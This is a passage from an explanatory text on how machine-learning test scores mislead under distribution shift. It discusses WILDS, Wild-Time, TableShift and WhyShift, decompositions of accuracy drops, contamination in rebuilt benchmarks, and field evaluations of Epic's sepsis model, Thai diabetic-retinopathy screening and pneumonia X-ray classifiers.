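| Noisy | No | Positive but weaker |

In simulations with a linear model, collecting more noisy data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one. A developer watching only the original test score would have seen steady improvement. The noise was extreme, with a 50% chance of corrupting each label, so the experiment shows that such a reversal is possible, not that it is common.

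### Are the benchmarks too kind?

Reversals may look rare because popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that cause them. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which then labels any animal on grass a cow. Relying on the background raises the test score as long as the test photographs have the same backgrounds, but lowers accuracy when cows appear on beaches.

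In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Under these conditions, test accuracy and accuracy after the shift should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined do show a strong positive correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids spurious correlations. In a later version of the paper, they recommend building new benchmarks around events such as a pandemic, which change many correlations at once.

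The argument gives us less reason to treat accuracy on the line as a general reassurance. But a benchmark that is useless for studying spurious correlations can still represent an ordinary deployment well. We can't tell from the conditions how often real shifts are of the harmful kind.

An average over a whole shifted dataset can also hide groups of cases on which models with higher test accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a method called OODSelect to find such groups in widely used benchmarks. Some made up more than half of the shifted data. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes one example, in which chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central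 chest cavity.

A search like this can pick out chance patterns, as the search for harmful shifts did on the artificial faces, so whether the groups make sense is stronger evidence than their size. The X-ray group makes sense because a hospital could recognise such patients and test the models on them separately. A heart clinic that adopted the model with the best overall score might get the worst one for its own patients.

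### Contamination in rebuilt language benchmarks

Rebuilding a test for language models raises a further problem, contamination, where the old test's questions were in the model's training data. Contamination inflates only the old score, so it belongs with overfitting in the first part of Recht and colleagues' formula, while a shift in difficulty belongs in the middle part. Either can make the new score lower than the old one, and a developer who sees only the drop cannot tell them apart.

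Miller and colleagues reported that a rebuilt version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, gave almost the same straight-line pattern as the rebuilt image tests. This is evidence that a language benchmark can shift without changing how models rank. The evidence is weaker for models trained on large parts of the web, since some may have seen the original questions and others not.

The line relating old and new scores can help separate the effect of distribution shift from that of overfitting. Suppose a group of models finished training before the original questions came out, and their accuracy falls from 80% on the old test to 75% on the new one. On the probit scale, that is a drop of 0.17. A later model scores 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one. If the new questions are harder for it by the same 0.17, its new score should be about 86.7%. The shift then explains 3.3 points of its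 10-point drop, leaving 6.7 for contamination or some other kind of overfitting. With 1,000 new questions, the measured 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a much smaller remainder would be hard to distinguish from chance.

This calculation depends on the later model following the same line as the earlier ones. Models old enough to be free of contamination are usually weaker, so the developer has to extend the line beyond the scores used to fit it. A new training method can also put a model on a different line without any contamination, as pretraining did with the wildlife photographs.

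Judging contamination only by the size of the drop is riskier. Easier new questions can hide contamination completely. If the developer picks the new questions from a harder pool by matching how many of ten people solve each one, the noise in those ten results will make the new test too hard, as it did for ImageNet, and every model will seem contaminated. Comparing each model with uncontaminated models largely removes this error, because the extra difficulty affects them too.

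## Benchmarks of naturally occurring shifts

The rebuilt ImageNet test set introduced a shift despite efforts to avoid one. Other benchmarks deliberately include shifts, using data that already came from several hospitals, countries or years. These benchmarks have correct labels on both sides of each shift, so anyone can compare the score a developer would have seen with the accuracy users would have got.

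### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to prepare the ten datasets in *WILDS*. The tasks include finding tumours, identifying wild animals and completing code. Every example comes with a record of its domain, such as the hospital, camera or code repository it came from.

Each domain *d* has its own distribution $P_d$, and the data on either side of a shift are a mixture of domains:

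$$P = \sum_d p_d P_d, \qquad Q = \sum_d q_d P_d.$$

Here the training data and any test set held out from them come from P. In some of the datasets, Q contains only domains that are absent from P. For example, the wildlife training photographs come from 243 cameras, and the shifted test photographs come from 48 others. In other datasets, P and Q contain the same domains in different proportions, as in the two-group example. The satellite images combine both kinds of shift, because Q contains new years but the same regions.

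A developer can reweight by domain only if nothing but the proportions of the domains has changed. The old data contains no images from a new hospital, so the developer has to hope that the new images resemble the old ones closely enough to reweight on some other feature.

The table gives the main results for five datasets, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Shift | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop |
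|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Tumour detection (Camelyon17) | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Cell images | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Online comments | Different mix of groups | Accuracy, average against worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |

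The sizes of these drops describe standard neural networks of 2020 and 2021, some of which had no pretraining. Larger pretrained models may have smaller drops. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust, but they generally did not help except on the online comments.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the measure. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The same wildlife models' plain accuracy fell by only 4.1 points, from 75.7% to 71.6%. For the online comments, 92.2% is the accuracy on all comments, while 56.0% is the accuracy on the worst group, where each group consists of either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention a particular demographic identity. Accuracy on a website would be 56% only if all its comments belonged to that group.

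In the satellite data, accuracy differed between regions only on images from later years, so reweighting an old test set by region would not have revealed the difference.

### What to compare the shifted score with

The error in a held-out score is the difference between one model's accuracy under P and its accuracy under Q. Koh and colleagues are more interested in how much accuracy a model loses because its training data came from somewhere else. To measure that, they train a second model on a mixture that includes some shifted data, and test both models on the shifted data. If *f* is the original model and *g* the second one, then

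$$A_P(f) - A_Q(f) = \big[A_P(f) - A_Q(g)\big] + \big[A_Q(g) - A_Q(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases, which remains even when the training data include the new domains. The second is the loss from training on other domains instead of the new ones. Koh and colleagues report enough results to calculate both for two of the datasets.

| | Tumour detection | Cell images |
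|---|---|---|
| Original model, held-out cases from P | 93.2% | 35.9% |
| Original model, cases from Q | 71.0% | 29.9% |
| Second model, cases from Q | 82.9% | 39.8% |
| Error in the held-out score | 22.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Loss from training elsewhere | 11.9 points | 9.9 points |

(The tumour model's accuracy at the new hospital is 71.0% here instead of 70.3% because one of the ten tissue slides moved to the second model's training set.)

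For the tumours, the error in the held-out score was almost twice the loss from training elsewhere, while for the cell images it was smaller than that loss. The true loss for the tumours is probably larger than the measured 11.9 points, because a single slide is very little training data. The new batches of cell images contained more of the cell type on which the models did best, which made them easier and hid part of the loss.

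A developer deciding how far to trust a test score needs the fourth row of the table, and a researcher comparing training methods needs the fifth. The main WILDS results include both kinds of comparison. The drops for wildlife and tumours are measured against the score on held-out cases from P, while those for cells and satellite images are measured against the score of a second model, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

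### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. This makes sense for a benchmark of training methods, since researchers can't test whether a method reduces a drop if there is no drop. But it means that WILDS provides no evidence about how common large drops are. If 10 shifts in 100 lowered a model's performance by 15 points and the other 90 had no effect, the average drop would be 15 points on a benchmark built with this rule, but 1.5 points across all 100 shifts.

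An appendix describes some of the shifts that did not qualify for the benchmark. Koh and colleagues tested models on Amazon reviews from other product categories and later years, and on Yelp reviews from new users and later years. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops in performance. They also excluded a shift to new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars.

Two other exclusions are less reassuring. In a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA, models generally did worse on new types of cell, but Koh and colleagues left it out for other reasons, including large differences in difficulty between cell types. They also left out records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between locations and racial groups, but training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so they concluded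 that the cause was noisier data for those groups and not the shift. Whatever the cause, a model tested in an easy location and deployed in a difficult one does worse than its test score.

### How much one new hospital can show

Testing a model at a new hospital is better evidence than testing it on more cases from the old ones. It is still only one hospital. Suppose that accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, and that a developer tests the model on *n* images from each of *k* randomly chosen hospitals. The variance of the average is

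$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn},$$

where σ² is the variance of a single result within a hospital. More images shrink the second term but leave the first alone. If τ is 5 points and the developer tests at one hospital, the standard error for the average hospital is at least 5 points, however many images that hospital supplies. A 95% interval would extend about 10 points either side. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 25 hospitals.

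If the model's average accuracy across hospitals is 85%, an unlimited number of images from one hospital estimates that average only as precisely as 51 images that each come from a different, randomly chosen hospital. Predicting one hospital's accuracy from another's has a larger typical error, √2 × 5 or about 7 points, because both hospitals differ from the average.

In practice nobody knows τ in advance, and estimating it requires data from several hospitals. Camelyon17 has 450,000 image patches, but they come from 50 slides at five hospitals. Koh and colleagues used three hospitals for training, a fourth to choose settings and a fifth for the final test. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

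The fifth hospital supplied 85,054 patches. If they were independent, the standard error of the accuracy there would be 0.16 points, yet accuracy at the two new hospitals differs by 14.6 points. Treating these hospitals as a random sample gives an average accuracy of 77.6% with a standard error of 7.3 points. With a sample of only two, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so the interval includes every possible accuracy from 0 to 100%.

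The new hospitals are not a random sample either. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, and they stopped training when accuracy at the fourth was highest. The first choice probably makes accuracy at new hospitals look worse than it is on average, and the second makes it look better.

The result also depends on the training run. Across ten copies of the model that differed only in the random seed, results had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the fifth hospital and 3.1 at the fourth. Two copies would typically be about 9 points apart at the fifth hospital, and results at the other four did not reliably show which was better. The average of ten runs estimates the training method's performance at the fifth hospital with a standard error of 2 points, but a hospital uses only one copy. Testing one copy is a poor guide to how another will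 perform, so a developer who retrains the model needs to test it again.

Results on most WILDS datasets were more stable. Excluding the two datasets that measure performance on small groups, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on in-distribution data. The instability that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of a model with equal test scores is therefore not universal. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on several domains and using another to choose settings may have reduced the instability.

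Accuracy also varied between sets of wildlife cameras. The same models were 62.7% accurate on photographs from 32 new cameras and 71.6% accurate on those from 48 other new ones, although the cameras were split between the two sets at random. Koh and colleagues attributed this partly to differences in the share of photographs with no animal.

Even two held-out sets from the original cameras, taken on different days, gave accuracies of 82.5% and 75.7%. Each set has more than 7,000 photographs, so the gap of 6.8 points is about ten times the standard error for independent cases. The photographs are not independent, however, because the cameras take them in bursts when something moves. A single camera can supply anything from one photograph to 8,494, and a passing herd can fill a large part of a test set.

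A developer with a fixed budget for labels should therefore spread them over as many domains as possible. With data from five hospitals, the developer can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been held out once. If τ, the standard deviation of performance across hospitals, is 5 points, the average of the five results has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points, and a 95% interval that accounts for the uncertainty in estimating τ extends about 6 points either side. These figures are approximate because the five models share much of their training data.

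### Later collections

Researchers have since built similar benchmarks for shifts over time and for tabular data (records with named columns such as age and income). *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) splits five datasets by date. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) provides 15 tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, which concentrates on the causes of each drop in performance. *TabReD* (2024) uses large datasets from industry.

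| Benchmark | Data | Typical shift | What its designers selected for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time | Photographs, medical records, text | Later years | Large drops from gradual change |
| TableShift | Tables about people and institutions | New region, school or social group | A statistically significant drop |
| WhyShift | Census and traffic tables | New state, city or year | Different mixtures of causes |
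| TabReD | Industrial tables with many columns | Later dates | Time-based splits and realistic features |

Wild-Time is the easiest of these benchmarks for a developer to imitate, because most datasets include dates. In its main test, Yao and colleagues trained models on data from earlier years, tested them on later years, and compared the results with those on held-out cases from the training years.

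| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

(The figures are accuracies, except that those for death in hospital are AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.)

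*Wild-Time* reports an average drop of 20% in its abstract, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score.

Accuracy does not always fall as the training data age. In the yearbook task, whose training photographs date from before 1970, models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Accuracy averaged 79.5% across the test periods but was 63.1% in the worst one. Testing on the most recent data is therefore more realistic than testing on a random split, but it samples only one stretch of the future, just as Camelyon17's final test samples only one hospital. Yao and colleagues also chose datasets that change gradually, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of sudden events.

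TabReD uses the same kind of time split. It reports that the splits and the large number of features challenged some models and techniques. It also acknowledges a bias towards industrial uses with large samples and drift over time, and the benchmark does not cover medicine, science or social data.

TableShift has the widest range of drops. The best tuned tree-based models lost 34.5 points when they predicted students' answers at new schools, but only 1.3 when they predicted income in a new region. The median loss was 5.1 points, even though Gardner and colleagues selected only tasks with a significant loss. (One of these, predicting who voted, has a gap of 2.6 points and a standard error of 1.6, which the usual 5% test would not count as significant.)

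Most of the variation in TableShift results is associated with changes in how common each label is. A model's in-distribution accuracy and the change in label frequency together account for 99% of the variance in its out-of-distribution accuracy. Label frequencies also change under other kinds of shift, as they did at both hospitals in the fever example, so this association does not establish that these are label shifts or that weighting by label would correct the test scores. Gardner and colleagues expect almost every real shift to be a mixture of types.

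### Dividing a drop between inputs and labels

A developer with labels from both P and Q can measure how much of a drop comes from each cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the observation that one can compare the relation of label to input only for inputs that occur in both places. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common under both P and Q:

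$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

Let $e_P(x)$ and $e_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates on input *x* under P and Q. The total change in the error rate is then the sum of three terms:

$$E_Q[e_Q] - E_P[e_P] = \underbrace{E_S[e_P] - E_P[e_P]}_{\text{inputs, P to S}} + \underbrace{E_S[e_Q - e_P]}_{\text{labelling}} + \underbrace{E_Q[e_Q] - E_S[e_Q]}_{\text{inputs, S to Q}}.$$

The first term is large when difficult but familiar inputs become more common. The second measures the effect of concept shift, where the inputs stay fixed and only their relationship to the labels changes. The third is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent under P.

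Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a classifier to distinguish between cases from P and cases from Q. They weight each case from P in proportion to *q*/(*p* + *q*) and each case from Q in proportion to *p*/(*p* + *q*). Neither fraction can exceed 1, so these weights avoid the extreme values that *q*/*p* can take.

The two hospitals with equal fever rates make a small worked example. In the test set, 60% of patients have a fever, and the model is wrong about 25% of them and 12.5% of the others. In both hospitals 36% have a fever, and S works out at 48%. The changes in the error rate, in points, are:

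| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P to S | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Labelling | 0 | +18.2 |
| Inputs, S to Q | −1.5 | −8.6 |
| Total | −3.0 | +8.0 |

(The column for B differs from its total by 0.1 because of rounding.) With labels, the difference between the hospitals is obvious.

The labelling term only roughly indicates how much error would remain after reweighting. For hospital B, the labelling term is 18 points, but the estimate would be wrong by 11 points after perfect reweighting on fever. The two differ because the remaining error averages $e_Q - e_P$ over deployment cases, while the labelling term averages it over S, where fever is more common.

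The division also depends on which features the analyst includes as inputs. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in how labels relate to inputs. When they added education and retrained, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Leaving out education had made a difference between the states' populations look like a change in that relationship.

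A similar effect appears in the WILDS satellite images when the analysis uses features learned by a neural network. With ordinary training, most of the drop in accuracy came from changes in the features. A method that forces the features to look alike before and after the shift reduced that part of the drop, but the part due to changes in the relationship between features and labels grew, and overall accuracy on the new images was no better.

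*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives a more detailed breakdown with confidence intervals. Its method requires the two distributions to cover the same inputs, whereas Cai and colleagues limit the comparison to inputs that both distributions cover.

### How much reweighting could recover

Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition to tabular data, using a well-tuned tree-based model for each shift. The *R*² column shows how closely a straight line fits the relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each.

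| Prediction and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to labelling | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
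| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the first five rows, changed labelling accounts for 7 to 16 points of lost accuracy, which weighting by inputs could not be expected to correct. Changed labelling accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of the pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 80%. The number of such pairs is also given there as 169, but that is the total number of natural pairs in the seven settings, so the number with large drops must be smaller.) In an August 2025 revision with eight datasets and 172 pairs, changed labelling was again the most common kind of shift.

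These shares probably do not carry over to images and text. Liu and colleagues point out that people usually label a photograph from its content, so the input contains most of what determines the label. A census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income. The 87% figure also covers only large drops, and input changes may play a bigger part in small ones. Still, much of the software that decides on loans, insurance and hospital care uses tables like these.

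The accuracy-on-the-line pattern was also weak where labelling changed. In those five rows, a model's accuracy on the original data explained at most half of the variation in its accuracy after the shift. Gardner and colleagues found a clear linear trend in TableShift, with a correlation of 0.81, but they pooled 15 tasks in one plot. Because some tasks are easier than others both before and after a shift, pooling produces a correlation even if the original score is little help in choosing a model for any one task.

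In the Puerto Rican case, the largest changes in labelling were among college-educated people in jobs such as management, law and teaching, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect that language mattered. Adding a census column on English proficiency shrank the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so a developer would need to find the right missing feature for each destination.

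Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the destination helped in choosing between models. Such a sample would also have shown that the test score was misleading. An estimate of the original model's accuracy from 250 randomly chosen Puerto Rican records has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the held-out Californian score was wrong by more than three times that.

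## Field studies of deployed systems

The benchmarks discussed so far use stored data, and nobody acts on the models' answers. Once a hospital adopts a model, staff respond to its output, and the hospital's practices affect which outcomes are recorded. Both can change the measured performance as much as a change in the patients can. The cases here are mostly medical because hospitals record what happens to their patients.

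Most of these studies report the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged, and a real drop must have another cause.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient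 in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The two AUCs therefore measure performance on different prediction tasks as well as at different hospitals.

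Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the choice of task matters. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the Michigan hospital and changed only which of the model's scores they counted. They defined signs of treatment as orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
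|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC varies by 0.40 even when the model, hospital and definition of sepsis stay the same. That is at least twice the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so a high score may partly reflect what a doctor already suspects. But predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model. When Kamran and colleagues moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, and a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the fall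 in Epic's model may therefore have nothing to do with its use of clinicians' orders.

The method may also make the model look worse than it is. It used each patient's highest score from the period that counted. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of the other patients stayed for at least 86 hours, so patients without sepsis had many more chances to get a high score. A model that produced random scores could therefore have an AUC below 0.5 on this test.

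### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that a hospital can train on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at nine hospitals in one system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three hospitals without local training. The table uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic also used to develop the model. The last column treats each score as a separate prediction of whether sepsis will follow within 8 or 12 hours.

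| Study | Hospital visits | Trained locally? | Did staff see alerts? | AUC per patient | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | No | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | No | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Wong and colleagues give Epic's own per-patient figure as 0.83 to 0.86, and Dutta and colleagues give it as 0.84 to 0.88. By that measure, the new version maintained its performance. A 2025 evaluation in one hospital's emergency department also found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version, compared with 0.77 for the old one. Local training probably helped by making the training data resemble the deployment data, although the version without it also did well per patient.

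The new version is better, but comparing AUCs of 0.63 and 0.89 exaggerates the improvement. Wong and colleagues ran the old version on the same patients as the new one, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. The highest figure is slightly above the range that Epic had originally reported.

One reason is that the newer studies include many people who visited an emergency department and went home. These visits made up 68% of those in Dutta and colleagues' study, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. With the same patients and scores, it was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules.

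The new version also seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect. Dutta and colleagues found little or no fall in AUC when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. However, AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

The largest gap in the table is between the two AUCs from Tuttle and colleagues. For patients who developed sepsis, the per-patient measure uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, so it ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, which typically lasted less than five hours and left little time for a false alarm. The per-prediction measure counts the false alarms and gives 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with 6 under the per-patient measure. When the researchers simulated silencing alerts for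 eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful alerts.

They also calculated the per-prediction AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This removes any increase in AUC that comes from risk being highest soon after arrival, which may partly explain why their figure is so much lower than the other two. The per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, while the per-prediction figure is more useful to nurses who have to respond to every alert.

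A hospital can't determine its alert threshold from an AUC. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to flag 60% of sepsis cases. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis was higher at Oregon Health & Science University (26%) than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (20%), even though the AUC was lower (0.85 versus 0.92), because sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon.

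### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Google built a system that detects it in photographs of the back of the eye. In earlier tests, such systems had scored above 90% on both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears). In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out Google's system.

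The system's designers had made it reject photographs below a certain quality. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

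Accuracy on accepted images doesn't measure this problem. If a system accepts 80% of images and is right on 95% of those, it gives a correct answer for 76% of all images. Stricter quality rules would reduce the share of images accepted and might well raise accuracy on those images, because blurred images are harder to read. The reported accuracy could therefore improve while fewer patients got an answer.

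The rejection rate depends on cameras, rooms and staff as well as on the model. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A developer who tested only on photographs from eye clinics would greatly underestimate the rejection rate in primary care.

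What happens after the system rejects an image also depends on the clinic's procedures. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed these procedures during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patients' records, and the clinics no longer automatically referred every patient whose image was rejected.

The system did well on the images it could read. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system had an accuracy of 94.7% and a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with a sensitivity of 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images. Its specificity was almost the same as theirs. Beede and colleagues did their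 fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy, probably this one, so the two papers may well describe the same deployment.

The 95% interval for accuracy, 93.0% to 96.2%, is about as wide as we would expect from 750 independent patients. The comparison with expert diagnoses therefore probably covered only some of the 7,651 patients, or gave them unequal weights. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure includes referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how often images were rejected.

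Evaluations of the sepsis model also omit some cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new version's scores in the first hour for patients without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. At the threshold where the model detected 60% of the remaining cases, it detected only about 42% of all cases.

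### Pneumonia detection and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, externally tested a neural network that no hospital was using. Their data were 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The neural network, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images, had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

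Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing the source was a great help. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. Ranking images by source alone therefore gives an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.92 - 0.20) = 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues found that, in chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems, knowing only which system an X-ray came from was enough to predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to recognise which system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

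This can account for nearly all of the difference between 0.931 and 0.815. Suppose a model always ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images and has an AUC of 0.80 within each source. In about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and the model gets all of these right. In about 25%, both images have the same source, and it gets 80% of these right. It gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its overall AUC is

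$$0.73 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.93.$$

Such a model could read Indiana's X-rays as well as it reads any others and still have an AUC of about 0.80 there. The held-out score was misleading because the model could raise it by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, which does not help a doctor who works in only one hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting training images so that the two sources differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one source, the model scored higher on held-out images but no higher in Indiana. Because the researchers changed the rates themselves, this is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of hospitals.

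Models trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai did worse on each other's images, but neither did significantly worse at a third site, in Indiana. This is weak evidence that they transferred well there, because only about 40 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.815 is correspondingly wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

Models built to detect COVID-19 had the same problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy was high on X-rays from sources seen in training and poor on X-rays from new sources. They suggested that the models had learned differences between machines or in patient positioning. Performance can also fall within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model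 had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, whose data were collected over a partly later period.

### How other tools did at new sites

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside evaluations of Epic's tools, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. A review of many evaluations can show how often performance falls, which a single famous failure can't. The review's sepsis results are for the old version of Epic's sepsis tool.

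| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC elsewhere | Range of individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
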